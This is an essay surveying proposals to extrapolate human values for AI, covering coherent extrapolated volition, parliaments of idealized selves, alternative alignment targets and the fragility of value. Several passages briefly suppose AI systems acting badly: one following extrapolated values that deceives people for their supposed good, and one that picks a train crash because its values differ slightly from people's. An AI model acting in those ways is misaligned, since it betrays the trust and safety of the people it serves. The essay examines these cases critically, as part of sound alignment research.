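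Opinion and conduct were only loosely connected among the students too. How strongly students agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at only −0.13 with the share of their later purchases that contained meat, and accounted for about 2% of the variation. Even their stated plans to avoid such meat predicted their purchases only modestly.

Suppose a philosopher becomes convinced after twenty years of reflection that eating meat is wrong, but still enjoys bacon most mornings. Railton's formula might favour her judgment, since she probably wishes she didn't want bacon. Brandt's might favour her appetite, because the desire has survived her repeatedly bringing the facts to mind. The two accounts would then disagree about her even though her reflection is complete and its result isn't in doubt.

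## How proposals to extrapolate human values for AI deal with sensitivity

An AI cooking this philosopher's breakfast would have to either serve the bacon or leave it out. CEV raises the same difficulty for everyone at once, because it would have an extremely powerful AI act on what people would want after changes nobody can observe.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) expects this kind of extrapolation to give unclear or conflicting answers, and he spends much of the essay on what the AI should do in those cases. The idealization procedure, which he calls a "dynamic", takes in detailed knowledge of a person's mind and produces an account of what that person would want. Programmers have to choose the first dynamic because they can't observe the answer directly.

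### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three terms for what can go wrong, and says he expects to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is unpredictability in the result of a single dynamic. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random, unknown or too hard to compute, her extrapolated wish about the banana has spread. Path dependence can cause spread, because the order in which a person encounters arguments may be unknown. But two equally good dynamics could each give a definite answer, and neither would have spread even if the answers differed.

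*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A man is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one. Bykvist's man, who will regret marrying if he marries and regret staying single if he doesn't, is muddled about a more important choice.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. Fred also plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but in fact because he hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky counts this as medium distance. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible, as Carlsmith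 does when galaxy Joe describes his favourite world.

Extrapolating a person further from who they are now (greater "distance") often makes the possible results vary more (greater "spread"). Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer named Fred and asks what code he would write for a safe AI. Fred would need years of education first, and different possible Freds would probably end up writing different AIs. But extrapolating further can also reduce spread. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person.

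### What the AI does when results spread

In the 2004 essay, the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly object. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open.

Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

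This seems a sensible way to handle disagreement between idealized selves, who may agree about disasters even if they disagree about what would be best. It is harder to apply when a warning covers almost every outcome. Galaxy Joe's objection to a world of happy puppies is formally a warning, but obeying every warning like it would rule out almost everything except his patterns of light. Yudkowsky limits the problem by making it easiest to veto narrow sets of outcomes.

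If spread and muddle become too great, the AI must leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says the attempt should then fail visibly and safely.

Two days after writing these rules, however, he had doubts about including them in the first dynamic. He now thought they belonged to a world that people might choose to live in later. Requiring broad agreement before an AI changes anything helps protect people from a bad extrapolation, but it also makes the programmers' original rules hard to change, even if those rules turn out to be bad.

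### What the definition assumes about agreement

Part of Yudkowsky's definition restricts CEV to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the AI act on people's extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

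So the clause doesn't assume people would agree about everything, but the AI will be of little use unless they would agree about something important. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect such agreement. Some disagreements depend on mistakes about facts, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks kind wishes reinforce each other while hostile ones cancel out. Two groups that hate each other want opposite things, but people who love everyone, as he says Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, want compatible things.

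The argument about hatred is plausible, but kind people can disagree too. A consequentialist and a deontologist may both care deeply about the six people in the trolley problem and still disagree about what should be done. The PhilPapers surveys give no sign that such disagreement disappears with study.

A contributor to the online discussion *CEV* objects that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate, because people differ most in their visions of who they would like to become. They suggest finding what humanity wants in common before extrapolating it. For example, Ruth, her brother and her sister might all want to keep their late mother's house. If an AI extrapolated their wishes separately, Ruth would give the house to the convent, her brother would sell it and her sister would live in it. If the AI started from their shared wish to keep the house, it could then take into account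 what it knows about the rotten roof. But it may also preserve a wish that none of them had thought much about.

Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent, and give up if that failed too. If the whole project gave an unacceptable result, he would let the programmers try about three approaches in total, but not sixteen. The limit matters because each extra approach adds another chance of a result that looks coherent by accident. If that chance were 20% for each approach, independently of the others, at least one of three would look coherent by accident about 49% of the time, and at least one of sixteen about 97% of the time.

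### Letting people decide how to extrapolate them

The definition also requires wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI checks whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out what his extrapolated self wants. If Harriet would rather her sadism didn't count, the AI leaves it out. This assumes that people have reasonably clear views about which of their desires should count, and that these views should take priority over the desires themselves, which Carlsmith questioned.

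It would also be circular to ask how someone would define wisdom if she were wiser. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by working in stages. He first asks how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then puts the question to the self who meets that definition, while keeping track of the growing distance from the original person. Each stage starts from the one before, so the result still depends on the first dynamic.

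The choice of starting point might matter a great deal. Yudkowsky hopes the first dynamic will eventually replace itself with whatever people would prefer, but he allows that different acceptable starting points could lead to different final dynamics, each best by its own standard. This doesn't much trouble him, as long as the result is a good place to live. He also accepts that a science fiction novel, or a bird singing outside the programmers' window, could alter humanity's distant future.

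As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A judge could probably recognize a catastrophe, but would have much more trouble telling a moral improvement from a mistake, because Yudkowsky expects even a good future to contain things that horrify us. He points out that in 1800 even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from that time might have wrongly rejected the year 2000 because of it.

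### A parliament of one person's selves

In their essay, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisors also apply to CEV. They consider a procedure, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths of development. The AI then appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote and trade.

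A parliament gives the AI a way to combine selves from different times, so it avoids Sobel's objection that there are too many voices. It also avoids both of his objections to the amnesia model, because no member has to remember several lives. But if a person can judge some lives only by living them, no member can compare all the lives, and each may misjudge its own. A parliament also doesn't clearly answer the worry that an idealized self would think the actual person better off dead, since such selves could win a vote if they had enough seats.

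Agnes's will shows how much the voting rule matters. Her ratings imply that at twenty she ranks the church first, then research, then the garden. At forty-five she ranks research first, then the garden, then the church, and at eighty the garden first, then the church, then research. If each self has one seat, the church beats research, research beats the garden, and the garden beats the church, each by two votes to one. The parliament goes round in a circle, as Francene did, although each member has a consistent ranking. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two it votes on first.

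| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church or research | Church | Church or garden | Garden |
| Research or garden | Research | Research or church | Church |
| Garden or church | Garden | Garden or research | Research |

The option that enters last wins. Changing the seats can also change the result. If the programmers follow three paths from age twenty and one from each later age, and the three paths from twenty all end in devout selves with the same ranking, the church beats research by four votes to one and the garden by three to two.

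The members could avoid the circle by agreeing to divide the £90,000, but the terms would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. If every member must consent and Agnes's old will stands when they don't, her forty-five-year-old self can block any trade, as she could under ParetoUD. If the cousin inherits when they fail to agree, all three have a reason to compromise.

crazy88's essay recognizes that seating needs care. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to a "vote by the mad". The programmers could exclude insane selves, but they would then need a standard of sanity, and a strict one might also exclude selves who were merely unusual.

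### Christiano's formal proposal

In 2012, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to specify such a process mathematically. Programmers would record enough about someone's brain to define a simulation of that person. The simulated person would be in an imaginary setting with practically unlimited time and computing power, where they could study, consult copies of themselves and build whatever tools they needed. At the end they would write down a utility function, and the AI's goal would be to maximize it. The AI wouldn't have to run the simulation, because it could reason about the likely result, much as a mathematician can estimate a number without calculating it exactly.

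Christiano's definition picks out one answer, whereas Yudkowsky's leaves many details for later. But a precise definition can still be sensitive. If the programmers recorded the brain a year later or stocked the imaginary library with different books, they would define a different calculation, and its answer might differ. The simulated person must also decide what order to read the books in and how to settle disagreements between copies, perhaps by setting up a parliament. Carlsmith imagines doing something similar with his ghost, and his doubts about deferring to ghosts he no longer understands apply here too.

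### Recent alternatives to extrapolation

Several recent papers avoid the problem by giving AI goals that don't depend on an extrapolated end point. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says that the framing of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) isn't very useful and denies that people's complicated, culturally learned ethics rests on a shared human core.

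*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree. It compares this axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. It replaces the idea of a single human will with an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, in which social progress is like sewing together a large quilt of many colours.

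The comparison with geometry suggests that a theory of AI safety doesn't need to assume convergence, but not that convergence is false. CEV also makes convergence a condition for acting rather than assuming it will happen. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much CEV would leave an AI to do. If the quilt is the more accurate picture, an AI following CEV might do very little beyond preventing disasters.

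In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose that an AI should aim to be competent at solving people's actual problems, under the fixed constraints that it be accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They also argue that we can test an AI for both today. They make honesty a constraint so that nothing can override it. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of a well-meant deception, but their proposal would forbid this.

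This makes the AI's conduct less sensitive to how anyone idealizes people, but mostly because the constraints settle fewer questions. Leaving money to a church, a laboratory or a garden is equally honest and lawful, so the constraints don't help Agnes's assistant choose which to recommend. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to the people concerned. The constraints also require some judgment. An AI could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, and Kazeev and Phan admit that how strictly an AI can enforce honesty depends on what the institutions using it will tolerate.

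In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, and name CEV as a precursor. But they don't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. They expect many people and communities to pursue different goals and to keep revising them, with no single institution in charge. One person might choose an assistant that only follows instructions, and another might authorize one to hold her to her long-term aims.

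Consent of this kind protects people well against having someone else's ideal imposed on them, but it doesn't remove the conflict between a person's selves. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice agreed to her assistant's rule about food and later tried to cancel it. A designer who wants to respect her choice still has to decide whether to follow her earlier agreement or her later attempt to cancel it.

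### An experiment with guided reflection

Some researchers have begun to build a little reflection into how an AI learns what people want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that talks to people about their judgments before predicting those judgments. Of the 30 participants they recruited from the University of Waterloo, 21 judged whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples near other agents' orchards, and 9 judged which people or animals a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

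The system first showed each participant a varied set of examples and asked for reactions. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. After the participant replied, the system asked about the example it found hardest to classify. It measured its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|,

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gave to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.1.

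Each participant then labelled 50 new scenarios. Blair and colleagues report that the reflective dialogue improved accuracy in predicting these labels by 9–12%, compared with a similar system that collected explained examples without the dialogue. The samples were small, especially for the car, but this is some evidence that asking people to think about their reasons helps an AI predict their judgments.

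The study is weaker evidence that reflection reveals values people already had. The dialogue gave the model more of each participant's own words, which could improve its predictions even if nobody's values became clearer. Participants also labelled the scenarios *after* the dialogue, so the model may have influenced the judgments it then predicted. If it had asked one participant to consider who owned each orchard and another to consider who was hungriest, they might have formed different ideas of respect. To measure sensitivity, an experimenter would have to give similar people different dialogues and compare their labels afterwards.

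### How much error a procedure can tolerate

Defenders of extrapolation can answer many of these worries by arguing that a procedure for discovering values, unlike a definition of value, only has to be accurate enough. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposal. If the AI needs two-thirds of people to agree before it acts, it doesn't matter where in that range the true figure lies. A small error would matter only if the threshold fell inside the range.

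The AI can also try to settle fewer questions. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to provide something like emergency first aid and otherwise leave the future to them. Similarly, Agnes's parliament can't agree on the best bequest, but under any sensible voting rule it will vote against leaving the money to the cousin.

The reply works less well against errors that every version of the procedure shares. If all the simulated selves are unusually fond of abstract argument because the programmers were, the selves may agree closely and still misrepresent the person. Running more simulations would then increase the AI's confidence but not its accuracy.

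It also assumes that there is a right answer for the procedure to find. There clearly is one for Fred and the diamond, but Yudkowsky says that all he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were, and "call it the right answer". This sounds more like defining the right answer than discovering it. He also doubts that there is a single theory of morality to find, and expects that people will have to settle some questions by deciding them. An AI that leaves those questions open makes no error about them, because they don't have right answers yet. When it can't wait, it has to act on an estimate, and how accurate the estimate needs to be depends on how much people lose if the AI acts on slightly different values.

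## Whether small differences in reflected values lead to large differences in outcome

Suppose two equally good procedures give Ruth slightly different values, and an AI has to act on one set. If it is only booking her a holiday, she will probably enjoy the trip either way. Yudkowsky's argument about fragility concerns an AI powerful enough to rearrange the whole future to suit its values.

### Yudkowsky's argument and its general form

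Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth, because losing just one value can ruin it: "A single blow and all value shatters." Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* reviews Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. An AI that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines, and one that didn't value consciousness might build a thriving civilization in which nobody feels anything. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would be this bad.

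The argument applies to agents in general, not only to AIs. It holds that if someone optimizes the future very intensely for one agent's reflected values, the result will be poor by the standards of another agent whose reflected values differ slightly. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with experience machines. If they still felt this way after reflection, Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that their ideal future would be about as worthless to Carlsmith as one full of paperclips. He finds this hard to believe, because although he dislikes experience machines, he would strongly prefer a universe of bliss to one of paperclips.

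The argument could also give a person reason to distrust her future self. Carlsmith points out that people's values may shift slightly when they read a book, fall in love or get indigestion. Someone who took fragility seriously enough would then want her self at this moment to control the future, because even next week's self might ruin it. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but he thinks the argument tends somewhat in that direction. The same reasoning would apply to two idealized Ruths who differ only because one thought about the convent before she thought about having children.

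### Why agreement on ordinary options can break down

The usual explanation for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a stand-in for what people want becomes unreliable when they pursue it hard enough. Two sets of values may rank familiar options almost identically. Intense optimization searches a far larger space of options, where the two rankings may barely correlate. The top option in one ranking could then be no better than a random option in the other.

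The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't rob the poor. But at the extreme, Alexander suggests, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns in enormous jewelled cubes.

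Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) has a less fanciful example. People who think well-being is pleasure and people who think it is getting what one wants both favour better health. Once everyone is healthy, increasing pleasure further might mean moving lives towards undifferentiated bliss, with few desires left to satisfy. Two idealized Ruths might likewise agree that she should sleep more and see her sister more often, but we could infer very little from that about how each would use the resources of a galaxy.

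*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives a small example of how near-agreement can lead to disaster. An AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI's ratings are the same except that it rates the crash 1, so it chooses the crash. If it could choose only among the three safe settings, it would choose the one people rate highest.

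They also prove a more general result for a simplified continuous world. However strictly researchers test an AI's values for similarity to human values, short of requiring an exact match, some set of values will pass the test and still lead to the worst possible outcome. The proof works by copying the human values and adding a very narrow spike at the worst state of the world.

This establishes that such values exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with them. Cross and colleagues admit that the values in their proof are not very natural, and it would be strange if careful reflection left Ruth unchanged except for an overwhelming love of train crashes. The AI researcher Katja Grace makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's examples. A human face looks badly wrong without a nose, but AI systems trained to produce faces hardly ever leave one out. How worried we should be about idealization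 depends on what kinds of differences it tends to produce.

### Reweighting a value and dropping it

Suppose an AI has one unit of resources to divide between quiet (x) and company (y), so that x + y = 1. One idealized Ruth values the result at 0.51x + 0.49y, while the other values it at 0.49x + 0.51y. The first would spend everything on quiet and the second everything on company. But if the AI follows the second, the first still gets 0.49 out of a possible 0.51, or about 96% of her maximum.

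Now suppose that the first Ruth values x times y, because quiet and company are each worthless to her without the other. She would split the resources evenly and get a value of 0.25. If the other Ruth values only x, she would spend everything on quiet, which the first Ruth would value at zero. The two would still agree about many ordinary choices, since both want Ruth to have more quiet as long as she has some company and its amount stays fixed.

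This suggests that reweighting a value does little harm and dropping one can be disastrous. Some other combinations complicate this.

| What the first Ruth values | What the other Ruth values | The other's choice of x | Share of her maximum the first gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51x + 0.49y | 0.49x + 0.51y | 0 | 96% |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | y alone | 0 | 96% |
| x times y | x^0.51 times y^0.49 | 0.51 | Over 99.9% |
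| x times y | x alone | 1 | 0% |
| x times y | 0.51x + 0.49y | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, the other Ruth has stopped valuing quiet completely, but the first Ruth loses little because company makes her nearly as happy. In the last row, both Ruths value both things, yet the outcome is still worth nothing to the first because the other thinks quiet can make up for having no company. So the loss also depends on whether the person who bears it can accept more of one thing in place of another.

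Cross and colleagues prove a general limit on how bad an outcome can be for one person when a different set of values selects it. The worst case is the outcome that person likes least among those in which getting more of one valued thing means accepting less of another. Some other set of values that includes all the same things will select that outcome, and no such set will select one the person likes less. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both serving meals and satisfying customers, but serves as many meals as possible and leaves nobody satisfied. In the first row of the table, the worst such outcome has no quiet at all, so Ruth gets at least 96% as long as the other Ruth wants more of both.

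Idealization could produce either kind of difference. Imagining distant lives more vividly might reweight Denny's concerns by changing how much he cares about those lives relative to his piano. The novel that turns an altruist into an egoist removes a concern altogether. Reflective equilibrium might also remove concerns, because it favors theories with few principles. If one idealized Ruth gave simplicity slightly more weight than the other, she might conclude that company matters only as a means to happiness and stop valuing it for itself. A small change in the procedure could therefore lead to the more damaging kind of difference.

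### Diminishing returns

One reply to the argument is that most good things matter less as people get more of them. Suppose the first Ruth values √x + √y, so that the first hours of quiet are worth more to her than later ones. She would again split the resources evenly. If the other Ruth has the same values but weights them 51 to 49, she gives about 52% of the resources to quiet rather than all of them, and the first Ruth loses less than 0.1% of the value she would get from an even split.

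But dropping a value does more harm when returns diminish. If the other Ruth values only quiet, the first Ruth gets about 71% of her maximum. If the first Ruth had valued x + y instead, with no diminishing returns, she would have lost nothing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a theoretical paper on AI systems whose goals leave out some of what people value, reaches the related conclusion that trading one valued thing for another may be worthwhile at first but can become harmful when returns diminish or each further gain means giving up more of something else.

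### Sharing and trade

In both examples, one Ruth decides how all the resources are spent. If each controls half instead, the Ruth who values only x spends her half on quiet, so the Ruth who values x times y can reach her maximum by spending her half on company. With only a tenth of the resources, the second Ruth would still get 36% of her maximum, compared with nothing if she controlled none.

Trade can also help when people value different things to different degrees. *Convergence and Compromise* describes an example in which most people would be almost fully satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant and free society, while a small group of utilitarians wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the utilitarians have the others. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted.

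Such bargains require each side to have some power. A parliament of one person's selves gives each of them power through a seat. If only one procedure's values have any power, the selves that other procedures would have produced have nothing to offer. Trade also invites threats, since a group can gain by threatening to create whatever others most want to avoid. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if people carry out such threats, the future could end up worse than nothing.

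Carlsmith thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent will control everything. People with different values already live together fairly well, partly because none is powerful enough to impose an ideal future on everyone else. A reader of his essay adds that if sharing the world with people whose values differ from ours were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too. But a balance of power doesn't guarantee a good result. Carlsmith doubts that a future divided among makers of staples, thumb-tacks and paperclips would be much better than one full of paperclips.

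### Limits on optimization

Another reply is to optimize less intensely. Cross and colleagues suggest building quantilizers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the available options instead of always taking the best. Suppose an AI follows the Ruth who values only quiet, but picks at random from the 10% of possible splits she likes most. On average, she gets 95% of her maximum, and the Ruth who values x times y gets about 19% of hers, instead of the nothing she would get if the AI always picked the best split for quiet. If the AI picks from the top half, the averages are 75% and 67%.

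This works well here because a little company makes such a large difference. If two selves' values have almost nothing in common, even a mild preference for one could leave little for the other. Someone also has to decide how large the top fraction should be, and every increase makes the outcome worse for the person whose values the AI is following. That loss seems acceptable when several procedures are equally good and nobody can say which of their results is right.

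### How narrow the target is

In the essay series *Better Futures*, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) asks how much of the future's potential people will achieve if they avoid extinction and similar catastrophes. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of it. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1. A best feasible future is roughly as good as things would be if they went exceptionally well. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between that future and extinction.

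This makes Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim quite demanding. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free, happy lives in peace and the natural world has recovered. If this future is worth less than 0.5, it would be better to toss the coin. They admit that this isn't intuitive, but they describe several ways even such a society could miss most of what was possible. It might be far too small, mistreat digital minds or hold the wrong theory of well-being. In another of their examples, a generation permanently fixes its unreflective values, which are far from those it would have reached through deep reflection.

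A simple model illustrates how one flaw could remove most of a future's value. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. In an example with six factors, a single factor of 0.03 brings the product down to 0.021, even though the six average 0.78.

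The result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If we averaged them instead, a typical future would be worth 0.5, and one low factor could reduce its value by at most a fifth. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying with examples such as someone whose life is going well except for severe depression. Depression like that spoils other goods, but losing a taste for music wouldn't spoil a life in the same way. It is hard to say how many of the things people value are more like freedom from depression than like a taste for music.

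Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't rely on this model, is that only a few views of value are easy to satisfy, and that these have serious problems of their own. On some views, value keeps growing in proportion to resources, so a nearly ideal future has to use most of the 20 billion galaxies that people could ever affect, and use them in almost exactly the right way. On other views, value has an upper limit. But if good and bad things are counted separately, a very large civilization with a tiny proportion of bad things could still contain enough of them to cancel most of the good.

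People might still reach a narrow target if they aim at it. *Convergence and Compromise* mostly doubts that reflection would lead them to do so. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought sees little reason to expect that much agreement, partly because people can also choose different procedures for idealizing themselves. Greater wealth might leave people with more to spend on others once they had satisfied their own wants. But billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, and people who do want to improve the world may disagree about how.

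Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to reach the right values and then trade with everyone else. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. After thinking through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is a personal judgment, and a future that scores low could still be a good place to live. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning against picturing such a future as barren, since our own world without its harms and pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

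MacAskill often writes of the "correct" moral view, but says that someone who rejects objective values can read this as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. On this reading, which view is correct depends on the process. If several processes are equally good and lead Ruth to different values, then several views are correct for her, and a future that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

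### When the two problems compound

The expected loss is large only if the procedure is unstable and the target is fragile, meaning that small differences in values lead to large losses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that changing a small detail of the procedure would give Ruth different values. If she would lose 4% of what she could have had by acting on the wrong values, her expected loss is 0.2%. If she would lose everything, it is 5%. If the chance of different values is 90% instead, her expected losses in the two cases are 3.6% and 90%.

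Evidence about one problem therefore can't settle how serious the two are together. Order effects and simulated reflection help show how often procedures disagree, but both selves may be glad to have either of the futures they disagree about. Examples of ruined futures help show how much harm a difference in values could do, but every reasonable procedure might agree that people should have both quiet and company.

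Someone who can't make the procedure more stable may still be able to reduce the harm from getting it wrong, by giving several selves a share or by optimizing less intensely. This is easiest when what's at stake can be divided. Agnes could split her bequest, but Ruth can't take permanent vows and also raise a family.
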